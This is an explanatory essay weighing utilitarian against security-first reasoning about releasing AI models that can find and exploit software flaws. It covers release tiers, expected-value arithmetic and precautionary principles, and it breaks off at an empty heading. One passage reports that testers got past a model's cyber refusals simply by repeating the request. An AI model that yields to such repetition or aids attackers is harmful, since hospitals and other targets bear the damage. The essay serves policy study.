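# Utilitarian and security-first reasoning about releasing dangerous AI capabilities

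## What releasing a dangerous AI capability means

A company that trains an advanced AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. For most capabilities this is a commercial decision, but it becomes a matter of public safety when the model has a dual-use capability, one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gave the mild early example of a language model that corrects grammar and translates but can also produce phishing messages and spam. By 2026 the argument had moved to more dangerous abilities, above all finding flaws in software. People who argue about releasing such an ability tend to reason in one of two ways. Some take a utilitarian approach and compare all the expected benefits and harms. Others take a security-first approach and ask whether the threats are under control before they consider benefits.

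### One ability, two kinds of user

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a program with an unnoticed flaw, and an AI model can find such flaws for anyone who asks. The hospital's technicians could use the model to learn what to repair, but an extortion gang could use it to learn how to get in, then copy the records or lock the hospital out of them. The model does much the same work for both groups, reading the program's code, finding a mistake and checking whether an outsider could abuse it, so whether the hospital is helped or harmed depends on who receives the answer. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" for this reason.

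Both halves of the example have real counterparts. In October 2026, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide that exposed sensitive data (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). A month later, suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, to find and exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program. They gained full control (root access) of a university's server (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*). The account of the attack comes from Amazon (Kovacs, 2026, *Amazon: China-Linked Hackers' AI Agents Exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*).

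### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Security specialists call a flaw of this sort a vulnerability. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, often a short program or specially built input. A patch is a software change that repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the software's maintainers do not know about it. The US standards agency NIST similarly defines a zero-day attack, in *Zero-Day Attack*, as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

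A defender who finds a zero-day reports it to the maintainers, who write a patch, publish it and wait for users to install it. An attacker keeps it secret, so the maintainers may learn of the flaw only after someone notices a break-in. Even then, users may have no patch to install. When The Hacker News described the MONAI Label attack, the flaw was public but no patched release existed.

A published patch protects only the people who install it. It can put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness. In March and April 2017, for example, NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, issued critical alerts telling hospitals and clinics to patch their systems. On 12 May the WannaCry virus, which encrypts a computer's data and demands a ransom, spread around the world. It affected at least 81 of England's 236 NHS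 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* of the attack. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled as a result of the disruption.

Every infected organisation was running Windows without the patch, or a version too old for Microsoft to support. The health department had no formal way of checking whether anyone had followed the alerts. The National Audit Office also reported that properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet, would have kept the virus out of even unpatched systems.

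Installing a patch can also be hard. On 17 November 2026 Oracle issued a fix for a flaw in Java, one of the world's most widely used programming languages. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the flaw, which could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Hospital teams had to search internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for affected copies, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Many copies of Java are built into other companies' products and may not appear in an organisation's list of its own software. The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser called the work a race to "patch before they hack." *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were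 trying to exploit the flaw two days after the fix came out, though nobody had confirmed a successful attempt.

AI makes this race harder for defenders in two ways. It brings more flaws to light, so there are more patches to install. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. AI also shortens the time attackers need to turn a newly published flaw into an exploit. New Zealand's NCSC makes this point in *Frontier AI* (2026), which advises organisations to assume that someone will break in. When a model finds a thousand flaws for defenders, the protection therefore depends on how fast maintainers can fix them and users can install the patches.

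### The range of release options

Solaiman laid out six levels of access to AI systems, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. Public debate often reduces these to a choice between open and closed, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later called a false dichotomy. Five options matter most for a dual-use capability. They differ in who can use the capability, who can see what users do with it, and whether the developer can take it back.

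| Option | Who can use the ability | Who can monitor use | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | The developer | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Vetted users only | People and organisations that the developer has approved | The developer, if the model stays on its servers | Yes, one user at a time if need be |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Any customer, as far as the safeguards allow | The developer | Yes |
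| Tiered access | The public in a restricted form, vetted users more fully | The developer, at every tier | Yes, for one tier or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody, beyond each user's own machines | No |

A dangerous capability still exists if the developer does not release the model. The developer's staff can use it, and so might an insider or a thief who copies the model. Outside defenders, however, cannot use it, and outside researchers cannot examine the model.

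Solaiman pointed out that a developer who restricts a model to vetted users cannot fully monitor whether they lend out their passwords or share their screens. The restriction is weaker still if these users can download the model, since any of them can pass the file on. Solaiman nonetheless considered vetting a useful barrier.

Hosted access means that the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can then add safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) meant to stop harmful use. Researchers also use the term "structured access", which means that the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the term to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Users can still sometimes prompt a model in ways that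 get around its refusals, and revoking an attacker's access does nothing about an exploit the attacker has already saved.

Tiered access gives users different abilities of the same model, depending on how they have been vetted. A company can therefore release a model without releasing all of its capabilities to everyone. For example, it can sell a model to millions of people for writing and programming, with filters that block most requests for exploits, and relax those filters for security professionals who prove their identity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expanded such a programme in October 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face.

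Open weights are the exception in the table. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model privately, adapt it and keep it for good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, acknowledges these advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A hospital, for example, could use such a model without sending its data to anyone. But publication also permanently ends the developer's control, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies that no one can monitor. Even if the safeguards are left in place, the model's refusals may be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

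A developer can also move between the options over time. OpenAI did so in 2019 with its early language model GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. A company that starts with vetted users can open up later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Developers also don't always control the timing. Solaiman recorded that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

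### Two frameworks for choosing

Under the utilitarian framework, the right release policy is the one with the highest expected total welfare for everyone it affects. The benefit of a faster repair at one hospital and the harm of a break-in at another count toward the same total, each weighted by its size and probability.

Under the security-first framework, a developer may release a capability only if the resulting threats, above all those from hostile states, stay below a set limit. The framework rules out any option that exceeds this limit, however large its benefits, and uses benefits only to choose among the remaining options.

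Utilitarian and security-first reasoning are ideal types, and most companies and officials mix them. Either can support or oppose a release. A utilitarian will withhold a model they expect to cause more damage than it prevents, and a security-first official can accept open weights for a model that gives attackers too little help to push a threat past the limit. The two conflict most clearly when a release is expected to bring very large benefits but would also push some threat past the limit. The utilitarian may then favour release, while the security-first official has to refuse.

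On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make generally available a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely." Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does.

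OpenAI faced a similar decision that autumn with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level can, given suitable tools and access, discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and build exploits for them without a human directing each step. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers due to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

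Each company drew on both frameworks. Anthropic warned that unguarded cyber abilities could strengthen the adversaries of the United States and its allies, which is a security-first concern. In the same announcement, it said its eventual goal was to deploy such models safely at scale for their many other benefits. OpenAI's rating set a security-first condition for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards" before release, and OpenAI offered the model widely once it considered that condition met. The two decisions can't be classed as one security-first and one utilitarian, because they were five months apart, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the launch, and it too kept the most dangerous part of the ability from the general public.

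## The utilitarian framework

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by its consequences. A utilitarian measures those consequences by total welfare. Nobody knows what releasing a model will lead to, so a utilitarian choosing a release policy has to work with probabilities.

### How the calculation works

The developer first lists the policies open to it, such as publishing the weights or keeping the model to itself. For each policy it lists the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each one is, and adds up the welfare of everyone affected. A patient in Nairobi counts the same as a patient in New York. The expected welfare of a policy is then

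sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × total welfare in that outcome)

and the right policy is the one with the highest sum.

Biologists faced this kind of choice before AI developers did, since a discovery about a virus can help both vaccine makers and terrorists. The philosopher Thomas Douglas set out the method for them in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, an essay in Rappert and Selgelid's 2013 collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*. He imagines a scientist who could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000.

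| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved or lost | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 47.5% | +5,000 | +2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 2.5% | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | −2,500 |

The project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives, compared with none if the scientist drops it. The scientist should therefore drop it, even though a vaccine is ten times as likely as an attack. The two choices would have the same expected number of deaths if the chance of an attack were 2.5%.

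In real cases, one discovery may lead to many attacks, some of which may be small. Doing nothing is also a gamble, because someone else may make the same discovery, so Douglas has the scientist compare one gamble with another. For an AI developer, the relevant probability is therefore the increase caused by the release (its marginal risk).

Welfare is also hard to measure. Douglas counts lives to keep the example simple but suggests quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length of life with health, as a better measure. These would capture the harm from a cancelled operation at a hospital under attack, but not the distress of a patient whose records leaked. Some economists deny that anyone can meaningfully add up different people's welfare. Douglas would still calculate with the best measure available, treat the result as an imperfect guide, and then consider what the measure missed.

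### Profit, national interest and openness

Douglas states explicitly that the values in his calculation are overall values, not values to the person deciding. A company's profit forecast can use the same arithmetic and reach a different answer because it counts only the company's own gains and losses. If an extortion gang uses the model to attack a hospital, the developer collects the subscription fees, but the hospital pays for most of the damage. The forecast can also undercount benefits, since the developer earns almost nothing when a volunteer uses the model to repair a free program that millions of people rely on.

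National cost-benefit analysis is closer to utilitarianism. Governments have long used it to compare the expected value of different options, for instance when choosing between power stations. But a government that counts only its own residents could approve a release that helps its software industry and exposes clinics abroad that are slow to install patches. Such analyses also tend to measure effects in money, even though losing the same sum can harm a poor person far more than a rich one. A utilitarian would include the clinics abroad and consider how the harm affects each person's life, not just its monetary value.

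People who believe in openness as a principle may want to publish whether or not the expected benefits outweigh the harms. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes a common belief among scientists that knowledge is good in itself. It quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bombs: "Secrecy strikes at the very root of what science is." Miller and Selgelid themselves treat free inquiry as a human right that can sometimes override national interests, though they accept that safety can override it.

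A more extreme position is that scientists need not morally assess the likely uses of their work at all. Douglas (2014) calls this "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, and concludes that the best argument for it supports only a very weak version, with little practical bearing on dual-use decisions. A utilitarian has to reject scientific isolationism outright, because the likely uses of the work make up most of the utilitarian calculation.

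A utilitarian can also count the benefits of open weights, to the extent that they improve people's lives. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups these benefits under outside oversight, easier research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. How much they count depends on the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

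### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give everyone a model that can find software flaws. The developer measures every effect in units of welfare, relative to not releasing the model. Ordinary uses such as writing and programming add 100 units, and faster repair of software adds another 40. Small attacks subtract 60. The release also has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe, such as a long failure of hospitals and power supplies across several countries, which would subtract 10,000.

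Without the catastrophe, release is worth 100 + 40 − 60 = 80. The risk of catastrophe subtracts p × 10,000, so release is better than withholding when p is below 80 ÷ 10,000, or 0.8%. If the harm from the catastrophe were 100,000, the limit would fall to 0.08%.

The figures are invented, but they show which estimates matter most. If the developer has overestimated the value of faster repair by a factor of two, the limit drops from 0.8% to 0.6%. If it has underestimated the harm of the catastrophe by a factor of ten, the limit drops to 0.08%. A developer could measure repairs carefully and still make the wrong decision because it estimated the worst case poorly.

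The example so far leaves out every option between full release and none. Suppose the developer can offer hosted access with safeguards. Some users find it less useful, so the general benefit is 70 and faster repair prevents 25 of harm. Small attacks do 35 of harm, which leaves a net benefit of 60 before counting the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that hosted access adds only a quarter as much of this risk as full release. If a catastrophe does 10,000 of harm, the options compare as follows.

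| Added risk from full release (p) | Full release | Hosted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +70 | +57.5 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +30 | +47.5 | 0 |
| 1% | −20 | +35 | 0 |
| 3% | −220 | −15 | 0 |

Full release is now best only when p is below about 0.27%. Hosted access is best from there up to 2.4%, and withholding the model is best above that. At 0.5%, full release is still better than withholding, so a developer who considered only those two options would choose full release and lose 17.5 units of welfare compared with hosted access.

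The psychologist Michael Smithson (2013), in *Unknowns in Dual-Use Dilemmas*, found another reason to include a middle option. Suppose a regulator can only ban research or leave it alone, and wants very good odds against misuse before leaving it alone. An expected-value calculation justifies that threshold only if the regulator believes a needless ban would destroy almost none of the research's value. Adding regulation as a third choice removes this requirement. In one of Smithson's examples, the regulator leaves research alone when the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, regulates it when they are between 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and bans it when they are worse. These thresholds are consistent with believing that a needless ban would destroy nearly a third of the research's value.

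### The probabilities are guesses

The probability of a bad outcome, p, has to be estimated. Miller and Selgelid describe the basic method, which multiplies this probability by how bad the outcome would be, but they warn against trusting the results too much. In their example, Australian scientists trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice added one gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted the result. They add that attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a probability can change after it is estimated.

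*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It adjusts the total for how the developer releases the AI model, with public hosted access set at 1, vetted access below 1, and open weights possibly above 1.

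Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, vetted access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm. But they chose the inputs themselves as illustrations, and they say the evidence is weakest on how well each form of release limits exposure, which is what a developer needs to know to choose between them. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to propose any figure. Their model also leaves out benefits, so it covers only the harm side of a utilitarian calculation.

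A developer who refuses to estimate how likely misuse is still has to decide whether to release. An expert who approves or blocks a release on instinct is also assuming something about that likelihood, and other people cannot easily check the assumption. Douglas suggests that writing the numbers down may make biases easier to notice. This only helps if the experts are honest about how little they know. Smithson reports that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, the true answer typically falls inside it less than half the time. People also underestimate dangers grouped together as "other", compared with the same dangers listed one by one.

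One remedy is to use a wide range of estimates and look for a choice that does well across it. Suppose experts in the worked example can say only that p is between 0.1% and 2%. The value of full release then runs from +70 to −120, so it could be better or worse than withholding. Hosted access runs from +57.5 to +10, so it beats withholding across the whole range, and its worst result is far better than that of full release. The developer can therefore make a reasonable choice without knowing p, but that choice still assumes that hosting removes three quarters of the risk. If hosting removed only half, hosted access would be worth −40 at the top of the range.

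Douglas also distinguishes the standard for whether a choice is right from the procedure for making it. Explicit calculation takes time and money, and biased people do it badly. A utilitarian may therefore get better results by following a simple rule or leaving hard cases to a committee of experts, while still judging that procedure by its expected results. For this reason, a utilitarian could adopt a fixed ceiling on risk, but would give it up if another rule did more good.

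### A tiny chance of a vast loss

If the catastrophe in the worked example caused 100 million units of harm, the limit on p would be less than one in a million. No test could show that a release was that safe. There is at least some evidence about the repair benefits and the small attacks, but they would hardly affect the decision.

The economist Martin Weitzman studied how this happens in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 units, which adds 10 to the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely, it also adds 10. If this pattern continues, the sum keeps growing for as long as larger losses are possible. If each tenfold larger loss is instead a hundred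 times less likely, the additions are 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and the total stays just above 11.

Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people do not understand how a system works well enough to put a narrow limit on the damage. Learning from data does not remove the problem, because disasters are too rare for people to learn much about the extremes. Weitzman found that in climate policy the effect of fat tails can easily outweigh the effect of discounting, which gives less weight to losses further in the future. Releasing a dangerous AI capability has some of the same features, because there is no long record of such releases and there is least evidence about the worst outcomes.

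Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up any certain, moderate good for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. A fanatical developer would withhold a model that would certainly save thousands of lives because of a claim that it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation. The developer would have to give equal weight to a claim that the model had the same chance of preventing the end of civilisation, and so might just as readily release it.

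Utilitarians have several replies, none of them complete. One is to apply the same scrutiny to both choices. Withholding a flaw-finding model also carries some risk of catastrophe, since defenders may miss a flaw that an attacker later uses. If that risk is 0.5% without release and 0.6% with it, only the difference of 0.1 percentage points counts against release. Many far-fetched scenarios cancel out in this comparison because they are about equally plausible with or without release. The reply does not help when the evidence suggests that one choice is riskier, as it would for releasing a model that gave many more people the means to start a pandemic.

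Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. A thousand releases, each with a risk just under the cut-off, carry a combined risk of about 0.1%, which nobody would ignore in a single release. A utilitarian could instead accept the result and spend heavily on avoiding unlikely disasters. That is consistent, but it lets whoever makes the least testable estimate determine the decision.

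Some people object to using expected value even for ordinary gambles. In Douglas's example, a finding is equally likely to have a good use worth 100 and a bad use worth −100. Publishing and not publishing both have an expected value of zero, so a strict utilitarian is indifferent, but a cautious person would rather not publish. The same disagreement arises in the worked example if p is 0.5% and full release is the only alternative to withholding. Each release then has an expected value of +30, so twenty independent releases have an expected value of +600, with nearly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. A strict utilitarian accepts that chance, but someone who thinks it rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse. Douglas notes that they can include the extra weight explicitly in the calculation.

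### Responsibility for what others do

In the calculation so far, 60 units of harm from small attacks count the same whether the developer supplied the attackers' tools or merely failed to stop the attacks. Many people think this is a mistake, and the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke explains why it might be in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013).

Uniacke starts from an old principle that causing a foreseen but unintended harm can be permissible if the good achieved is important enough. Dual-use cases do not fit this principle neatly, because the harm comes about only if another person chooses to do wrong. She argues that someone who did not commit the wrong can still share responsibility for the harm if they can reasonably foresee what the other person will do and give them the means or opportunity to do it. A bartender who serves drinks can foresee that a customer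 will one day drive home drunk. Someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a family is hiding may foresee that the Gestapo will hurt a hostage, but has not given them the means. According to Uniacke, a person who meets both conditions has a strong but not absolute duty to prevent the harm, and this duty is stronger than a bystander's.

A developer seems to meet both conditions if it tests its model, finds that the model can build exploits, and releases it anyway. The developer knows what the model can do and that criminals want to do it.

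The attacker's free choice can also count in the developer's favor. Douglas notes that a critic of utilitarianism might discount misuse on the grounds that the scientist does not intend it, only allows it, and is at most an accomplice to someone else's crime. So people who agree that the developer's role matters may still disagree about whether the resulting harm should count for more or less. Uniacke's argument seems to fit AI release better, because the developer takes an active step that makes the crime easier.

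A utilitarian would reply that a patient harmed by an attack on a hospital is no better off if the attackers got their tools from someone other than the developer. A patient at another hospital, where software went unfixed because the developer withheld the model, also counts. A developer that gives special weight to the harm it enables may choose a policy under which more people suffer, in order to reduce its own involvement.

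Suppose the special weight means that the developer counts every harm it enables twice. Small attacks then count for 120, which leaves a net benefit of 20, and the catastrophe counts for 20,000. The limit on p falls from 0.8% to 0.1%. The test becomes eight times as strict because the net benefit falls to a quarter of its earlier value while the weight of the catastrophe doubles.

In practice, the two views often recommend the same precautions. Uniacke's duty to prevent harm would lead a developer to vet users and watch for abuse, and a utilitarian supports the same measures whenever the harm they prevent outweighs the benefits lost by restricting use. The views differ when some serious misuse would remain despite the best available safeguards. The utilitarian then releases the model if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, while someone who accepts the special duty may withhold it.

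A similar disagreement arises over who bears the harm. Miller and Selgelid note the criticism that utilitarian reasoning is too one-dimensional, because people's rights may override a larger benefit to others. For example, a release could make millions of programmers slightly more productive while harming patients at a few badly protected hospitals. Evans (2015) objects in *Dual-use decision making* that multiplying the size of an effect by its likelihood also neglects the social setting in which people use a technology. A utilitarian can answer part of this by estimating more carefully who will use the model, against whom, and with what advantage. But if the expected benefits still outweigh the harms, a utilitarian will accept the harm to the patients.

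### Irreversible choices and the cost of delay

The calculation also changes when the developer can learn something before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but one that builds cannot restore the wilderness if people come to value it more. Preservation therefore has extra value because it keeps both choices open while the government learns. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value", often shortened to option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse.

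Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in this sense, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing carries no risk of catastrophe and is worth 80, as before. There is a 10% chance that the model is much more dangerous than it looks and that publishing it would bring a 4% risk of the catastrophe valued at −10,000. Publishing would then be worth 80 − 0.04 × 10,000 = −320. The expected value of publishing now is therefore 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 320 = 40. That is better than never publishing, so a developer who had to choose today would publish.

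Now suppose that a year of hosted access would reveal which case is true. The developer could then publish the weights if the model proved safe and withdraw the model if not. Leaving aside what happens during the trial year, that plan is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 units, which is 32 more than publishing today. Those 32 units are the value of the chance to learn, which the developer would lose by publishing today. A utilitarian thus has a reason to prefer hosted access to open weights even when open weights have a positive expected value.

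The reason to wait is weaker if the developer learns little during the year. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. A developer can learn some facts about AI just by waiting, such as how well defenders cope with the flood of new patches. Others emerge only when people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that open weights let more researchers evaluate a model and test it for vulnerabilities, so keeping them closed can slow the learning that justifies the wait. Hosted access is a compromise, because the developer learns from real use and can still stop it.

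Delay also harms people. While the developer studies its model, hospitals run software that the model could have helped repair, and a patient's death caused by a break-in is as irreversible as the publication of a file. Hosted access prevents some of this harm, but it doesn't help organisations that are barred from sending their data to an outside company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight release, therefore subtracts welfare for every year of waiting. If each year of waiting reduces welfare by 20 units in the example above, a one-year trial is worth 72 − 20 = 52, which still beats immediate publication, at 40. If the developer needs two years to learn the same thing, the trial is worth only 32, and the developer should publish now.

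Utilitarianism by itself therefore does not favour release. Anyone arguing for broad access on utilitarian grounds has to show that the benefits are large, the added risk of catastrophe is small, and a more restricted release would not do better. Another utilitarian who estimates the added risk to be a few tenths of a percentage point higher can reach the opposite conclusion.

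## The security-first framework

A utilitarian calculation weighs the harm from a possible attack along with all other harms and benefits. Under the security-first framework, a developer rules out every policy that is too dangerous before comparing the benefits of the rest. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge rejects any design that might not carry the traffic, then chooses among the rest on cost.

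### How strict the limit is

In the strictest version, any increase in the threat outweighs any benefit. A developer would have to choose the policy with the least risk and could consider benefits only to break a tie. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

A ceiling on risk is less strict. The developer or a government sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as 0.1%, and any policies below it can then be compared by their benefits.

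A presumption against release puts the burden of proof on the developer, which withholds the model until strong evidence shows that the threats are under control. This version doesn't require an exact probability, but someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be.

The same variations appear in environmental policy. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Steve Clarke sorts versions of the precautionary principle by how they relate to cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says governments should not postpone cost-effective measures just because the science is uncertain. Clarke reads this as a repair to cost-benefit analysis, and a utilitarian could accept it. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 requires the people proposing an activity to prove their case, which amounts to a presumption against the activity. A 1994 declaration on protecting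 the seas comes close to absolute priority, saying that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop the activity.

Clarke complains that people who call for precaution often don't say which version they mean. He found three ways to read one principle written for dual-use biology: as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as a reminder to include certain harms in that analysis, or as a ban on research until scientists have met every safety concern. The claim that an AI company should put security first is ambiguous in the same way.

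### The worked example with a ceiling

In the earlier example, full release of the flaw-finding model is worth 80 units if no catastrophe follows. If full release adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm, its expected value is 80 − 50 = +30. It would still be prohibited under a rule that a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that risk.

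It also forbids hosted access in this case, because hosting adds a quarter as much risk, or 0.125%, which is still slightly too much. The developer has to withhold the model and give up the 47.5 units that hosted access was worth. The two rules compare as follows at other levels of risk.

| Added risk from full release | Highest expected welfare | Choice under a 0.1% ceiling | Welfare given up |
|---|---|---|---|
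| 0.08% | Full release (+72) | Full release (+72) | 0 |
| 0.2% | Full release (+60) | Hosted access (+55) | 5 |
| 0.5% | Hosted access (+47.5) | No release (0) | 47.5 |
| 3% | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |

The ceiling is not always the stricter rule, however. Suppose full release adds a risk of 0.09% and the catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm. The release now has an expected value of 80 − 90 = −10, so a utilitarian would refuse it. But it still falls under the ceiling, which limits the probability of the catastrophe regardless of its severity.

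The developer's choice among the options that pass depends on whether it keeps counting their remaining risk. If it treats that risk as acceptable and compares only ordinary effects, full release scores 80 and hosted access 60, so it chooses full release, which has an expected net harm of 10 units. If it keeps counting the risk, it chooses hosted access, which is worth 60 − 22.5 = +37.5. A careful security-first developer would therefore keep counting risk after the check. It would then never choose a release that lowered expected welfare, and would differ from the utilitarian only in ruling some options out.

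Capping the risk of each release also does little to limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many releases. A government could cap the total instead, but it would then have to divide the allowance among competing companies.

### Why protection might come first

The developer gave up 47.5 units in one row of the table because of the ceiling. Defenders of the ceiling can justify such losses on the grounds that people need protection from attack before they can enjoy anything else. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where nobody is safe there is no farming, trade or learning, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. He called life in such a place "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short." By the same reasoning, a hospital gains little from better software if attackers keep shutting it down.

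This argument supports requiring a minimum level of security more than always increasing it. A hospital can't treat patients under constant attack, but it can with a small risk of attack, and it would treat fewer if it unplugged every computer to remove that risk. Hobbes wrote that the safety a ruler owes the people includes the other contentments of life as well as bare survival. His reasoning therefore fits a ceiling on risk better than absolute priority for security.

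Hobbes also held that people owe a ruler obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, which makes protection the state's side of a bargain. The security scholar Rita Floyd (2024) defends a modern version of this view in *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, arguing that states have an overriding duty to protect people on their territory from real threats to their existence, using emergency measures if certain conditions are met. But this duty falls on governments. A company has made no such bargain with the public, so its duty needs another basis, such as Uniacke's argument about people who knowingly supply the means for a crime. The state's duty is also strongest toward people inside its borders, so a government could fulfil it by reserving a flaw-finding model for its own hospitals.

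Another premise is that some losses can't be compensated. An insurer can pay for ruined computers, but no payment helps a patient who has died, and if an attack destroyed a whole society, nobody would be left to compensate. People who put security first conclude that such losses don't belong on the same scale as benefits like faster programming. A utilitarian can reply that societies already accept small risks of death for convenience, as when they raise a speed limit. This reply is persuasive for individual deaths but weaker for the collapse of a society, because a country that raises its speed limit still has ambulances and courts to deal with the crashes.

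The last premise is that the harm comes from attackers who choose their targets. Suppose one hospital in a hundred has left a system unprotected. A random fault has a 1% chance of striking that hospital, but a competent attacker will seek it out every time. A developer that tests its model against typical targets and averages the results will therefore underestimate the damage. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, it makes sense to plan for the opponent's most damaging move.

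But real attackers don't always want the most damage. An extortion gang needs the hospital to stay in business long enough to pay, and a government may fear retaliation. A utilitarian can also account for the attacker's choice by estimating which target the attacker will pick instead of averaging over all of them. So the premise is a reason not to average over targets, but it does not show that a fixed limit should replace a calculation that estimates the attacker's choice.

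### When nobody knows the odds

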